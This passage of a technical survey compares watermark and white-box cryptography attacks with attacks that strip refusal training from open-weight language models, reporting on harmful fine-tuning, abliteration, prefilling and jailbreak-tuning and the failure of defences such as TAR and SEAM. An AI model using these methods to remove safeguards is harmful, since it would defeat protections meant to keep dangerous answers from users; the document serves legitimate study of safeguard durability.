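Some developers now simulate the attack while they embed the mark. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, did this for merging, in which users average the weights of two or more models. At each training step they blend the marked model with the unmarked original and adjust the weights so that the blend still carries the mark. With one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by as much as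 51. Fine-tuning still cut detection from about 98 per cent to between 15 and 25 per cent.

Xue and colleagues did something similar for fine-tuning, by estimating which change to the weights would erase the mark and training against that change. Their detector wrongly flagged 5 per cent of unmarked texts. It caught 70 per cent of marked texts after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37 per cent after 1,500. For the best earlier marks in their comparison, the figures were 48 and 23 per cent.

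A few results show the trade-off that the removal game requires. In *SAME* (2026), a removal method called MEraser reduced the model's general usefulness as it suppressed the mark, and stronger suppression reduced it more. But this was one attack on one mark, and a different attack might avoid the damage. *EditMark* (2025), which writes its mark by editing a small number of weights, lists removal by attackers who adapt to the scheme among its limitations.

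### A removal game for refusals

The removal game can be adapted to refusals, although the version here is an analogy, not a published definition. Its quality limit also meets part of the requirement in Aaronson's open question about backdoors, because it means that removing the behaviour must make the model less capable.

Before the game starts, the developer has to fix five things:

- the methods the attacker may use, such as fine-tuning, direct editing, merging and wrappers;
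- the total computing power, including preparation and failed attempts;
- the data the attacker starts with, including any harmful questions with answers and any other models;
- a harm score $H$, and the value $h$ that counts as success;
- a quality score $Q$, and the largest acceptable loss, $\ell$.

The developer then releases a model $\theta$ that refuses harmful requests, and the attacker returns a program $\theta'$. A referee tests it on harmful requests that the attacker hasn't seen. The attacker wins if

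$$H(\theta') \ge h \quad\text{and}\quad Q(\theta') \ge Q(\theta) - \ell$$

A developer might, for example, allow any change to the weights that takes up to 1,000 hours on one graphics chip, and give the attacker 500 harmful questions with answers. The attacker could win by getting the altered model to give correct, usable answers to half of the referee's questions while its score on a general test drops by no more than five points. The harm score has to measure whether the answers are right, not just whether the model complies.

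The game also needs a rule for attackers who could succeed without the released model. If a similar model without refusals is already public, the attacker can just hand that in and win, although the safeguard hasn't failed in any useful sense. Barak and colleagues' definition of a software watermark deals with a similar problem by comparing the attacker with someone who has only query access. Here the comparison would be with the best attacker who has the same computing power, data and other models but no access to $\theta$:

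$$\Pr[\text{win with } \theta] \le \Pr[\text{win without } \theta] + p$$

The refusal is unremovable, on the stated terms, if this holds for every attacker within the limits and $p$ is small. The limits have to be actual numbers, because the usual limit in cryptography, polynomial running time, would allow an attacker to train a new model from scratch.

Existing tests of refusals already specify many of these terms, but a proof would have to cover every attack within the limits, including ones nobody has tried.

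### Which parts of the proofs don't carry over

Removing the watermark takes a much larger change than embedding it because the attacker doesn't know which direction to move in. In the watermark formula, an attacker who knows $\Delta$ needs a change only as long as the owner's, so the factor of 68 falls to 1. With refusals, the attacker can find the direction through fine-tuning or abliteration. Making the refusal signal random and secret doesn't restore the gap, because fine-tuning on examples works even if the attacker doesn't know the signal.

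The watermark proof also relies on the attacker being unable to find a good model without the mark, even though one exists, because the owner started with it. A version without refusals exists too, because the model could answer harmful questions before refusal training. If the developer has published that version, the attacker can use it directly. Otherwise, the attacker needs to find only some nearby weights that produce the answers, not the exact earlier ones.

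A watermark detector can tolerate partial removal in a way that refusals can't. It adds up weak evidence from a hundred or more tokens, so it may still detect a half-strength mark in a longer text. But an attacker who gets a model to answer half of all harmful questions already has many of the answers, and can often reword the others and try again.

The owner of a watermark can also keep the detector private, and some schemes depend on this. Quach and colleagues report that an earlier scheme, by Kim and Wu, fails completely if the attacker can submit programs and learn whether they carry the mark. Quach and colleagues' own scheme withstands such an attacker, so access to the detector doesn't always defeat a scheme. But a proof for refusals would have to assume the attacker has this access, because anyone can check whether a model has answered a question.

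The punctured-key argument is harder to dismiss. The attacker can't repair the program at $z$ because the code contains the correct value only in encrypted form, inside the note, and the attacker doesn't have the decryption key. Refusal training leaves the withheld answers unencrypted in the weights, so the argument doesn't apply to it. It would apply much better to a model that had never learned the answers. Even then, an attacker may be able to find the dangerous knowledge in a library, whereas learning $f_s(z)$ requires one of the owner's secret keys.

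## What failed when white-box cryptography and software checks were broken?

For decades, film studios, game publishers and payment companies have sent protected software to machines they don't control, mostly without proof that the protection would hold. Attackers have broken much of it. Some extracted a secret key, while others deleted a check or copied the program, and these attacks defeated different goals.

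### A cipher with its key inside

A streaming service sends a film in encrypted form, and the player on the customer's device needs a key to decrypt it. A customer who finds the key can give it to anyone. White-box cryptography is meant to prevent this by merging the key into the cipher's code so thoroughly that nobody can extract it. *On the Security Goals of White-Box Cryptography* (Alpirez Bock, Amadori and colleagues, 2020) describes a second use in payment apps, where the phone's owner is honest but malware on the phone may try to steal the credentials that authorise payments.

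Most of this work concerns the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher that uses a key, often 128 bits long, to turn one 16-byte block into another. In theory, a perfect white-box AES is a table that lists the output for each of the $2^{128}$ possible inputs, because an attacker who has the table learns nothing they couldn't learn by querying the cipher. Rivain (2017), in *White-Box Cryptography*, notes that this table wouldn't fit into $10^{27}$ terabytes. The impossibility theorem doesn't cover AES, so a compact version may be possible, but nobody knows how to build one.

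### The 2002 design

Chow, Eisen, Johnson and van Oorschot published the first white-box AES in 2002. It used a network of small lookup tables because a single table for the whole cipher would be too large to build.

AES works in rounds. In a typical round, the program combines each byte $x$ with a key byte $k$ using XOR (which compares two strings bit by bit and outputs 1 where they differ), replaces the result according to a public substitution table $S$, and mixes the bytes in groups of four. Chow and colleagues put most of this into tables with 256 entries, such as

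$$T[x] = S(x \oplus k) \times (2, 1, 1, 3)$$

Each entry holds the four bytes that $x$ contributes to its group, and other small tables add the contributions. The program no longer contains the key byte explicitly, but anyone could work it out from $T$ because $S$ is public.

The designers therefore masked every table with random encodings, which are secret one-to-one scramblings of its inputs and outputs. If table $R$ follows table $T$, the program contains

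$$T' = g \circ T \circ f^{-1}, \qquad R' = h \circ R \circ g^{-1}$$

The first table scrambles its output with $g$, and the second undoes $g$ before applying its own operation, so the network still computes AES. A single masked table reveals nothing about its key byte, because for any other key byte, some choice of $f$ would have produced the same table.

Rivain notes that this also holds for a chain of tables, but not for the whole network. In 2004 Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi recovered the key by analysing groups of tables together. When an attacker treats all the tables for one group of four bytes as a single unit, the encodings inside it cancel out and only those on its inputs and outputs remain.

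Lepoint and Rivain (2013), in *Another Nail in the Coffin of White-Box AES Implementations*, published a further attack on the same design, and its main idea is easy to follow. The attacker varies two of the four input bytes and looks for different inputs that give the same scrambled output byte. An encoding never sends two values to the same place, so the unscrambled bytes must be equal too. Each match gives an equation such as

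$$2 \cdot S_0(\alpha) \oplus 3 \cdot S_1(0) = 2 \cdot S_0(0) \oplus 3 \cdot S_1(\beta)$$

Here $S_0$ and $S_1$ are unknown functions that each combine an input encoding, a key byte and $S$, and the multiplication follows AES's rules. The output encoding no longer appears in the equation. With enough matches, the attacker can solve for the unknown functions and then the key.

Later designers added random disturbances, larger encodings or alternative versions of AES. Rivain lists three such designs, from 2006, 2009 and 2010, which other researchers broke in 2010, 2012 and 2013.

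### Reading the key from a trace

All these attacks required the attacker to understand the design, so companies began keeping their designs secret. Secrecy helped until 2016, when Bos, Hubain, Michiels and Teuwen published an attack that works without knowledge of the design. Bos, Hubain and colleagues (2017) stress in *White-Box Cryptography* that the attack needs neither the tables nor expensive reverse engineering.

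The attack, differential computation analysis, adapts a method for attacking smart cards. A chip's power use varies slightly with the data it handles, and an attacker who measures it over many encryptions can find the key statistically. In the white-box setting, the attacker can record the data directly:

1. Run the program on many different inputs and record every value that it reads from or writes to memory. The record of one run is called a trace.
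2. Guess one byte of the key. For each input, use the guess to predict one bit that an ordinary AES would compute, such as the first bit of $S(x \oplus k)$.
3. Measure how strongly this prediction correlates with each recorded bit across all the runs.
4. Repeat for all 256 possible values of the key byte and keep the one with the strongest correlation.

A 128-bit key has 16 bytes, so the attacker tests 4,096 guesses instead of $2^{128}$.

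The random encodings should destroy the correlation, but they are often too small and never change. Many designs scramble four bits at a time to keep the tables small. Rivain tested random four-bit encodings on 1,000 samples and found that usually one, two or three of the four output bits still correlated with the unscrambled bit. With eight-bit encodings, the correlation was too weak to use.

Smart cards resist the original attack by mixing fresh random numbers into each calculation. A white-box program can't rely on this because, as Bos and Michiels point out, the attacker can switch off its source of randomness. The program can only derive random-looking numbers from its input, which the attacker also controls.

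### The WhibOx contests

Public contests have tested how long secret designs can protect a key. Anyone could submit a program with a hidden key without explaining its design, and anyone could download the programs and try to extract the keys. The first two contests used AES, and the next two used ECDSA, a digital signature scheme.

| Contest | Task | Entries | Longest survival |
|---|---|---|---|
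| 2017 | AES | 94 | 28 days |
| 2019 | AES | 27 | About 51 days |
| 2021 | ECDSA | 97 | At most 2 days |
| 2024 | ECDSA | 47 | Almost 5 days |

Attackers broke every entry. In 2017 only 13 of the 94 lasted more than a day. In 2019 three programs, all by Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko, were unbroken at the deadline, but attackers broke them soon afterwards. The pair had also written the 2017 winner. The results page of the WhibOx contest (2024) credits 46 breaks to a single team, mostly from Germany's federal office for information security. That team also came second among the designers.

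The strongest entries defended specifically against trace attacks, and Goubin, Rivain and Wang (2020), in *Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks*, explain how they fell. One defence splits each sensitive bit $x$ into $n$ shares:

$$x = x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus \dots \oplus x_n$$

Any $n-1$ of the $n$ shares look random. On a smart card, measurements are noisy, so combining the shares gets much harder as $n$ grows. A white-box attacker has no noise and can record all $w$ values in a trace, guess part of the key, and solve a system of linear equations to find which values add up to the predicted bit. The work grows roughly as $w^{2.8}$ and doesn't depend directly on $n$. This attack, together with a lot of reverse engineering, broke the 2017 winner.

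Biryukov and Udovenko responded with a formula that linear equations can't capture, $x = ab \oplus c$, where $a$ and $b$ are random bits. But $ab$ is zero three quarters of the time, which makes $c$ equal to $x$, so the older correlation attack works again. In 2019 they therefore combined both defences, shuffled the order of operations and obfuscated the result. Goubin and colleagues located the shares by tracing which values fed into which others, and broke all three programs.

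The contests don't reproduce commercial conditions exactly. According to slides from the 2019 WhibOx contest, compiled programs were limited to 20 megabytes and one second of running time, and attackers received the source code. A company can use a larger program and replace it regularly. Still, many of the people who attacked these programs had a few weeks and little to gain except points.

### Whether any published design still stands

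In *WBSLT*, Shi, Gao and colleagues (2026) searched the literature from 2002 to 2025 and found 11 concrete white-box designs for AES and similarly built ciphers. Researchers had extracted the keys from all 11.

Shi and colleagues propose a design that leaves part of each step's calculation to the next group of tables. This makes it hard for an attacker to isolate a group that performs one complete step, which the attacks on the 2002 design require. Their optimised AES needs about 10 megabytes of tables. They argue that it withstands the known attacks but give no formal proof of security. Nobody seems to have published a break yet, but the design appeared only in February 2026, and some earlier designs lasted three or four years before they were broken.

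At least one published white-box AES therefore remains unbroken, though the evidence for its security is mainly its designers' own analysis. In *Haystack ciphers*, Charlès and Udovenko (2025) define what a defence would need in order to resist attacks that require no knowledge of the design. They conclude that nobody has clearly achieved even this minimum, though they think it is feasible with existing tools.

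### Four goals for a white-box program

Until 2013, researchers had mostly asked whether an attacker could extract the key. Delerablée, Lepoint, Paillier and Rivain then exactly defined four goals. Their definitions assume a public compiler, a procedure that takes a key $k$ and some random numbers and outputs a program that encrypts or decrypts with $k$.

- Unbreakability means that an attacker who holds the program can't recover $k$. More exactly, any attacker who runs for at most time $\tau$ succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$.
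- One-wayness means that an attacker who holds an encryption program can't use it to decrypt a random message.
- Incompressibility means that an attacker can't produce a program smaller than a set size $\lambda$ that is right on all but a fraction $\delta$ of inputs.
- Traceability means that if customers combine their copies into a pirate program, the vendor can identify at least one of them from it.

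The four researchers also showed that a cipher designed for the purpose can meet several of these goals. Their example uses a mathematical group whose size $\omega$ is secret, and encrypts a message $m$ by computing $m^e$. The released program contains a much longer exponent,

$$f = e + r\omega$$

where $r$ is a large random number. Multiplying any member of the group by itself $\omega$ times gives 1, so $m^f = m^e$. The owner can make $f$ as long as they like, though the program slows down as it grows. An attacker who found a shorter exponent with the same effect could subtract it from $f$ and get a multiple of $\omega$, which the security proof assumes to be infeasible. Decrypting without the key is also infeasible, under the same kind of assumption that protects RSA encryption. None of this helps a vendor who has to use AES.

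The tracing scheme resembles a watermark. The vendor picks secret test messages $c_1, c_2, \dots, c_n$ and makes customer number $i$'s program fail on the first $i$ of them. If a pirate program fails on $c_{57}$ but works on $c_{58}$, customer 57 was involved, since only that customer's program treats the two messages differently. The vendor can find this point by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 stages for a million customers. The scheme works only if the compiler hides the deliberate errors well enough that pirates can't correct them.

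Traceability is a form of removal resistance, because pirates want a working program without the mark. It also depends on confidentiality, because anyone who extracts an AES key can write a small program with no errors in it, which defeats both incompressibility and traceability. The key also lets them decrypt, which defeats one-wayness. An attacker might decrypt messages without finding the key, and the WhibOx contest (2019) offered bonus points for this.

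### Copying the program and leaving the key

Even if nobody could break a vendor's white-box AES, a customer could copy the whole decryption program and give it to friends, who could decrypt the same films. This attack, called code lifting, doesn't require extracting the key. Malware could likewise copy a payment app to another phone and spend the owner's money there.

Chow and colleagues recognised this in 2002 but argued that making attackers rely on the installed program was still useful, since a program is harder to pass around than a 16-byte key. Alpirez Bock and colleagues argue that security against key extraction gives no meaningful protection on its own in most uses. Even a virtual black box would leave these vendors exposed, because a copy of it works as well as the original.

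One response is to make the program too big to copy conveniently. Cryptographers have designed ciphers that depend on very large tables, and they measure what an attacker can do with only part of a table. In *Security in the White-box Setting*, Chakraborti gives the example of an attacker who has copied a quarter of the entries. If encrypting a message takes $s$ lookups, the chance that the attacker has every entry needed is about $(1/4)^s$, which for 64 lookups is one in $2^{128}$. An attacker who copies the entire table can encrypt any message. A cipher called Yoroi tries to limit slow, continuous theft by updating its tables, but Chakraborti reports that other researchers broke it within a year because the old and new tables were not independent.

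Another response is to bind the program to a device, so that a copy doesn't work elsewhere. Alpirez Bock and colleagues describe a way to do this using indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and a secret function inside a hardware chip, though it is far from practical. Using an argument modelled on the impossibility theorem, they also build an artificial cipher whose key anyone can extract from every software-only version, but which can be secure when the program needs the chip.

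### Checks that an attacker can skip

A payment app may ask for a password before it encrypts anything. This protects the owner only if a thief can't cut the encryption code out of the app and run it without the password step. Alpirez Bock and colleagues call this requirement application-binding, which is a kind of removal resistance.

They decided not to define it formally, partly because the app could perform any kind of check, and each would need its own definition of success. An attacker who controls the phone could also record the correct password when the owner types it and replay it to a copy of the app. A definition could forbid this attack, but they thought that would be arbitrary because the attacker is assumed to control everything else.

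Defences inside white-box programs have a similar weakness. Rivain warns that an attacker can detect and delete dummy operations, and can bypass tests for interference. The designer therefore has to hide the defences too, to make them hard to remove.

Software vendors can protect a check more directly by having the program inspect its own code, which is stored in memory as numbers it can read like any other data. A self-checking program calculates a checksum, a short value that depends on all the code in some region, and compares it with the value for the original code. If someone has deleted the licence check, the two values differ and the program stops. An attacker could delete this comparison too, so designers add many checksums that cover one another's code, and the attacker has to disable all of them.

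The expected values don't need to be secret, because knowing them isn't enough to make altered code pass. This is removal resistance with very little confidentiality, and it looked promising for a while.

In 2005 Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji published a generic attack on programs that use checksums to detect changes to their own code. Van Oorschot had also helped design the 2002 white-box AES. A processor fetches instructions from memory to run them and reads data from memory to calculate with it, and a checksum reads the program's code as data. The attacker keeps an original and an altered copy of the program, and changes the operating system so that the processor runs instructions from the altered copy but reads data, including the code being checked, from the original.

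Every checksum now comes out right, however many there are and wherever the designer put them, so the attacker doesn't have to find any. The attack requires control of the operating system, which the owner of a computer normally has.

Later that year, Giffin, Christodorescu and Kruger published a way to detect the attack. The program rewrites one of its own instructions and then runs it. Under the attack, the new instruction goes into the copy used for data while the processor keeps running the old one from the other copy, so the program can detect the mismatch. This defeats the generic attack in its original form. But the test is also code on the attacker's machine, so the attacker can look for it and delete it, or change the operating system again to keep the two copies consistent where necessary.

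### A stolen key and a deleted check

DVD encryption failed when a player key was exposed. Each disc carries many encrypted copies of the key to its film, and each licensed player has a player key that decrypts one of them. In 1999 the Norwegian teenager Jon Lech Johansen and two collaborators released DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs using a player key from Xing's software player, which had protected it poorly. They didn't need to alter Xing's player, because they could write their own program.

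One player key opened nearly every film on the market. Other programmers soon found that the cipher was so weak that they could calculate more player keys, so withdrawing the first one would have achieved little. The loss of secrecy also undid unrelated restrictions. Licensed players refused discs from other regions and prevented viewers from skipping certain notices, but a program written from scratch could leave out both restrictions.

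The checks failed in the PlayStation game *Spyro: Year of the Dragon*, released in 2000. The game tested whether it was running from an original disc and used overlapping checksums to detect changes to its code. Gavin Dodd, one of its programmers, described the design in 2001. When the game detected a change, it kept running at first, but removed items the player needed or caused other trouble much later. A pirate who thought the checks were gone might therefore have to play for hours to discover that some remained.

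Pirates took more than two months to produce a fully working copy. Dodd considered this a success, because games sell a large share of their copies soon after release. The pirates had to change the program until it ran normally without an original disc, and they could check whether they had succeeded by playing it. They didn't need to recover a key that would open other games. Their work applied only to this game, but anyone could use the finished copy.

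The table sorts the cases by the goal that failed.

| Case | What the attacker did | Goal that failed |
|---|---|---|
| White-box AES of 2002 | Analysed groups of tables and recovered the key | Confidentiality |
| WhibOx entries | Recovered keys, often from execution traces | Confidentiality |
| DVD encryption | Took a key from one player and wrote a new program | Confidentiality, which also made the players' restrictions avoidable |
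| Code lifting | Copied the whole program and used it unchanged | Neither; the vendor needed to limit copying |
| Self-checksumming programs | Ran altered code while the checksums read the original | Removal resistance |
| *Spyro: Year of the Dragon* | Disabled the disc tests and checksums | Removal resistance |

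## How well do refusal training and tamper-resistant training survive attackers with the weights?

Pirates needed more than two months to disable the copy-protection checks in *Spyro*. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and other researchers undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents (recounted in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025). The model was closed, so they had to use OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. Someone who has downloaded a released model can fine-tune it without going through any company.

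### Why refusals come out so cheaply

Ten examples are far too few to teach a model a dangerous subject, so the answers it gave afterwards must have come from knowledge it already had. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) makes the more general point that harmful fine-tuning often removes a model's refusals without adding any new ability. The attacker therefore only has to change which questions the model will answer, which takes much less work than teaching it the subject.

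Refusal also depends on a small part of the network. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues traced it to a single direction in the model's intermediate values, and abliteration exploits this finding. A typical language model passes several thousand numbers from one layer to the next, and the attacker has to block only one direction in the space they form. Other researchers weakened refusals by removing a few neurons.

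Finally, the attacker can easily tell whether an attempt has worked, so a defence has to withstand every variation they try.

Refusals can also weaken by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests, with very little loss of ability. A company that adapts a model for customer service may weaken its refusals without noticing.

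Developers designed ordinary refusal training to withstand adversarial prompts, which it does fairly well, but not attackers who can change the weights. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make refusals survive such changes, and two of the best-known methods, TAR and SEAM, take very different approaches.

### TAR and simulated attacks

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) is the method that Tamirisa and colleagues proposed along with their definition of a tamper-resistant safeguard. The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, then repeats four steps:

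1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy as an attacker would.
2. Measure how harmful the copy has become.
3. Work out which change to the original weights would have made the attacked copy less harmful.
4. Make that change, along with one that preserves the original model's ordinary abilities.

In symbols, the developer looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\bigl[L_{\text{harm}}(A(\theta))\bigr] + \lambda_2\,L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

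Here $A$ is a simulated attack that the developer picks at random from a set, and $A(\theta)$ is the model after that attack. $L_{\text{harm}}$ is high if the attacked model is harmful, and $L_{\text{keep}}$ is high if the unattacked model has become worse at ordinary tasks. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between these losses. For refusals, $L_{\text{harm}}$ comes from direct preference optimisation and is low when the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

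Doing the third step exactly would take too much computing power, because the developer would have to trace how a small change in the original weights affects every later step of the attack. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift $\delta$, so that $A(\theta) = \theta + \delta$. It calculates the best change at the shifted weights and applies it to the original ones.

The choice of $L_{\text{harm}}$ strongly affected how long the defense lasted. Earlier researchers had tried to make the attacker's error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this for weapons-related knowledge, the defended model produced very large errors in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker soon reduced them. They got better results by training the attacked model to spread its predictions evenly over many words. By the end of training, this defense lasted through each simulated attack.

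The simulated attacks lasted 64 steps, and most of the attacks in the tests lasted 500. An early version of the paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but the published version claims resistance to attacks of hundreds of steps.

TAR protected refusals only modestly in its designers' own tests. After five fine-tuning attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, jailbreak attempts succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time on average with TAR and 72.5 per cent without it. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

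TAR did much better when Tamirisa and colleagues used it to suppress knowledge. On multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing scores 25 per cent, the undefended model scored 70.5 per cent and the TAR model averaged 35.2 per cent across 26 attacks. But TAR also lowered the model's score on unrelated subjects from 67.3 to 54.7 per cent, a large loss for users who have no interest in weapons.

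### SEAM and the self-destructing model

Wang and colleagues designed SEAM to make a successful attack worthless. An attacker can still train the model on harmful answers, but that training is supposed to destroy the model's general abilities.

Let $g_a$ be the gradient for harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient for ordinary ones. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient. SEAM adds a term to the developer's training that measures how closely the two gradients line up:

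$$L_{\text{sd}}(\theta) = \cos(g_a, g_b)$$

Minimising this term pushes the two gradients towards opposite directions. Suppose an attacker then takes one small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the error on harmful examples. The error on ordinary examples, $L_b$, becomes approximately

$$L_b(\theta - \eta g_a) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\,\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|\cos(g_a, g_b)$$

If the cosine is negative, the last term of the formula increases the error, so each step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else.

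One or two steps wouldn't do much damage, so SEAM also moves the model away from harmful answers before release, so that the attacker has to take more steps to get back to them. A third term trains the model to refuse harmful requests properly. Without it, the model's general performance fell almost to the level of guessing even before any attack.

Training on the cosine directly would require knowing how each weight's gradient responds to a change in every other weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is about 49 quintillion numbers. Wang and colleagues instead shift the weights very slightly, recompute the gradients and estimate the effect from the difference.

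Wang and colleagues tested SEAM mainly on Llama-2-7B. Before any attack, it lowered the model's average score on four general tests only from 51.6 to 50.8. Weak attacks left the defended model useful and safe. The strongest attack pushed its general score below 30, which is close to chance on some of the tests. They called this a no-win situation for attackers. They also tried mixing the harmful examples into ordinary training data, which might have preserved the model's abilities during the attack. With the largest share of harmful examples, the undefended model's harmfulness score rose to 76.6 out of 100 and the SEAM model's rose to 9.5.

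In the tests of SEAM, an attack counted as successful if harmfulness rose above 10 while the general score stayed above 30. No attack in the main comparison met both conditions. In a separate test using categories of harm that SEAM's training hadn't covered, the weakest attack met both, with a harmfulness score of 11.7 and a general score of 49.7. This was a narrow failure, and a model with that harmfulness score would still refuse most harmful requests.

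The formula also shows the limits of SEAM's protection, because it only describes what happens when someone follows the gradient for harmful examples. It doesn't apply to an attacker who gets the answers in some other way, or who finds a way to change the weights that avoids the damage. Wang and colleagues left it to future research to study attacks that pursue a harmful goal while preserving the model's abilities.

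### Running the same attack again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested TAR and an earlier defence called RepNoise, which tries to turn a model's internal representation of harmful material into random noise. They mostly used the kinds of attack that each defence was claimed to resist. They chose the version of TAR that suppresses biosecurity knowledge, because TAR's designers had reported only marginal benefits for refusals.

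Qi and colleagues began by repeating three of Tamirisa and colleagues' own attacks with the same code and defended model, running each attack five times with different random numbers. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third recovered some of the knowledge, scoring about 45 per cent. These scores fell within the range Qi and colleagues observed, so the original measurements were genuine. But the best run of each attack scored above 60 per cent, close to the model's score before TAR.

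RepNoise had a similar problem. Its original test code always presented the attacker's examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, the attacker's best of five runs made the defended model about as harmful as an undefended one in most cases they tested.

An attacker can repeat a failed attack, so a low average success rate gives little protection. An attack that works one time in five has an 89 per cent chance of working at least once in ten independent runs. The attacker needs five runs on average, so the defence multiplies the cost by five. That is a real benefit, but the attack remains inexpensive because each run costs very little.

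Averaging over different attacks hides the same weakness. The early version of the TAR paper reported an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which fine-tuned the model on the same data with different settings. One of those 20, which used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs less compute, had already largely broken the defence in the original tests. Since the fastest successful attack determines a model's resistance, the average was a poor measure of it.

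Qi and colleagues also looked into why some attacks on TAR failed. The attacker's error jumped in the first few training steps, and they suspect that this instability damaged the model before it could relearn anything. When they used a steadier form of training, the attack recovered most of the knowledge every time. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their $L_{\text{harm}}$ partly to avoid a defence that works only in the first few steps, but TAR still seems to have depended heavily on those steps.

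Much of the suppressed knowledge also remained in the model. An early TAR model scored no better than guessing on the standard biosecurity test, but above 45 per cent when Qi and colleagues changed the format of the questions. A later version fixed this but was overly cautious about harmless biology. Fine-tuning on harmless material alone brought back much of what both TAR and RepNoise were meant to remove. The TAR model even answered some harmful requests that the original model would have refused.

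### Attacks that skip the training

TAR and SEAM both assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues tested two attacks that require no training, abliteration and prefilling, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts from the BeaverTails test set that got a harmful answer, as judged by another language model.

| Model | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
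|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| With SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| With TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |

SEAM made the model safer for ordinary users but did little to stop abliteration. This is expected from the gradient formula, because abliteration never follows the gradient for harmful examples and so doesn't trigger the damage.

The figures for abliteration overstate how easily an attacker would succeed. Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 variants of the attack and counted it as successful on a prompt if any variant produced a harmful answer. A real attacker could also try 96 variants, but would then have to work out which answers were useful. With that many tries, a judge that occasionally misclassifies harmless answers as harmful could also inflate the figures.

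Kuo and colleagues therefore repeated the test with fewer variants, chosen for their performance on a separate set of prompts. Against SEAM, a single variant broke 58 per cent of prompts, so SEAM's failure doesn't depend on many tries. Against TAR, one variant broke only 6 per cent, barely more than with no attack, and ten broke 15 per cent. TAR offered some protection, although it wasn't designed for this kind of attack.

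That protection came with a large drop in general ability. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question, the ordinary model scored 68.0 per cent, the SEAM model 63.0 and the TAR model 47.4. Guessing would score 25, so TAR removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. TAR may appear safer partly because the model gives worse answers to everything. SEAM lowered the score by five points here, but by less than one in Wang and colleagues' tests. Kuo and colleagues trained their own versions of both defences, using a different model and different data from Wang and colleagues, which may explain the difference.

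The attacks, by contrast, barely reduced the models' quality. After abliteration, the ordinary model's score fell by one point and the SEAM model's by one and a half, while the TAR model's rose by one. These changes are well within any reasonable limit on lost quality in the removal game.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026) also found the same weakness in Qwen3.5-9B, in a small Llama model with a self-destructing safeguard, and in SafeLM, whose developers built safety into its pretraining. The attacks either combined malicious standing instructions with prefilling or removed the refusal signal from the model's intermediate values. They substantially increased harmful responses, including in the models with safeguards against harmful fine-tuning.

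### Adding abliteration to the training

Kuo and colleagues also proposed abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), a defence that applies TAR's basic idea to abliteration. At each training step, the developer abliterates a copy of the model, choosing the layer where this does the most harm, and then adjusts the original so that the abliterated copy is worse at producing harmful answers. Developers can use ART alone or add it to another defence.

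On Gemma3-1B, a small model from Google, ART alone lowered the success rate of abliteration from 93 to 49 per cent. Adding ART to SEAM lowered the rate from 80 to 64 per cent, and adding it to TAR lowered it from 76 to 55 per cent. ART alone also made the model refuse 11 per cent of harmless requests, up from none, but when Kuo and colleagues added it to TAR, such refusals fell from 13.5 to 5 per cent.

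A separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compared abliteration with fine-tuning. Its figures for abliteration are much higher than those in the table above, so the two sets aren't comparable.

| Defence | Harmful answers after fine-tuning | Harmful answers after abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR with ART | 43.0% | 67% |

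ART helped against abliteration and did nothing against fine-tuning. TAR helped mainly against fine-tuning, the attack it simulates. Combining them gave some protection against both, but the attacker can choose whichever attack works better, and abliteration still worked on two thirds of the prompts. Given TAR's 83 per cent, its good result in the earlier test may not be reliable.

SEAM's result is harder to reconcile with the original claims, because SEAM was built to resist fine-tuning. The table doesn't show how useful the models remained after fine-tuning, so the SEAM model may have lost much of its ability while still complying. Even so, 73 per cent is far above the near-zero harmfulness that Wang and colleagues measured after their strongest attacks.

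### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

These studies used different models, attacks and measures of harm, so their results are hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to apply the same tests to every model. They tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 released models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. Seven of the nine were malicious, and the other two were harmless fine-tuning that a business might do.

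For each model and attack, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. A grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

For every model, at least one attack pushed this score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model to respond to a jailbreak, produced the highest score in 14 of the 21 models, and ordinary harmful fine-tuning was nearly as effective. Attacks on the intermediate values of the larger models did comparatively little harm. Kuo and colleagues' results therefore don't mean that training-free attacks are always the strongest, though such attacks need little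 compute and some defences are not designed to stop them.

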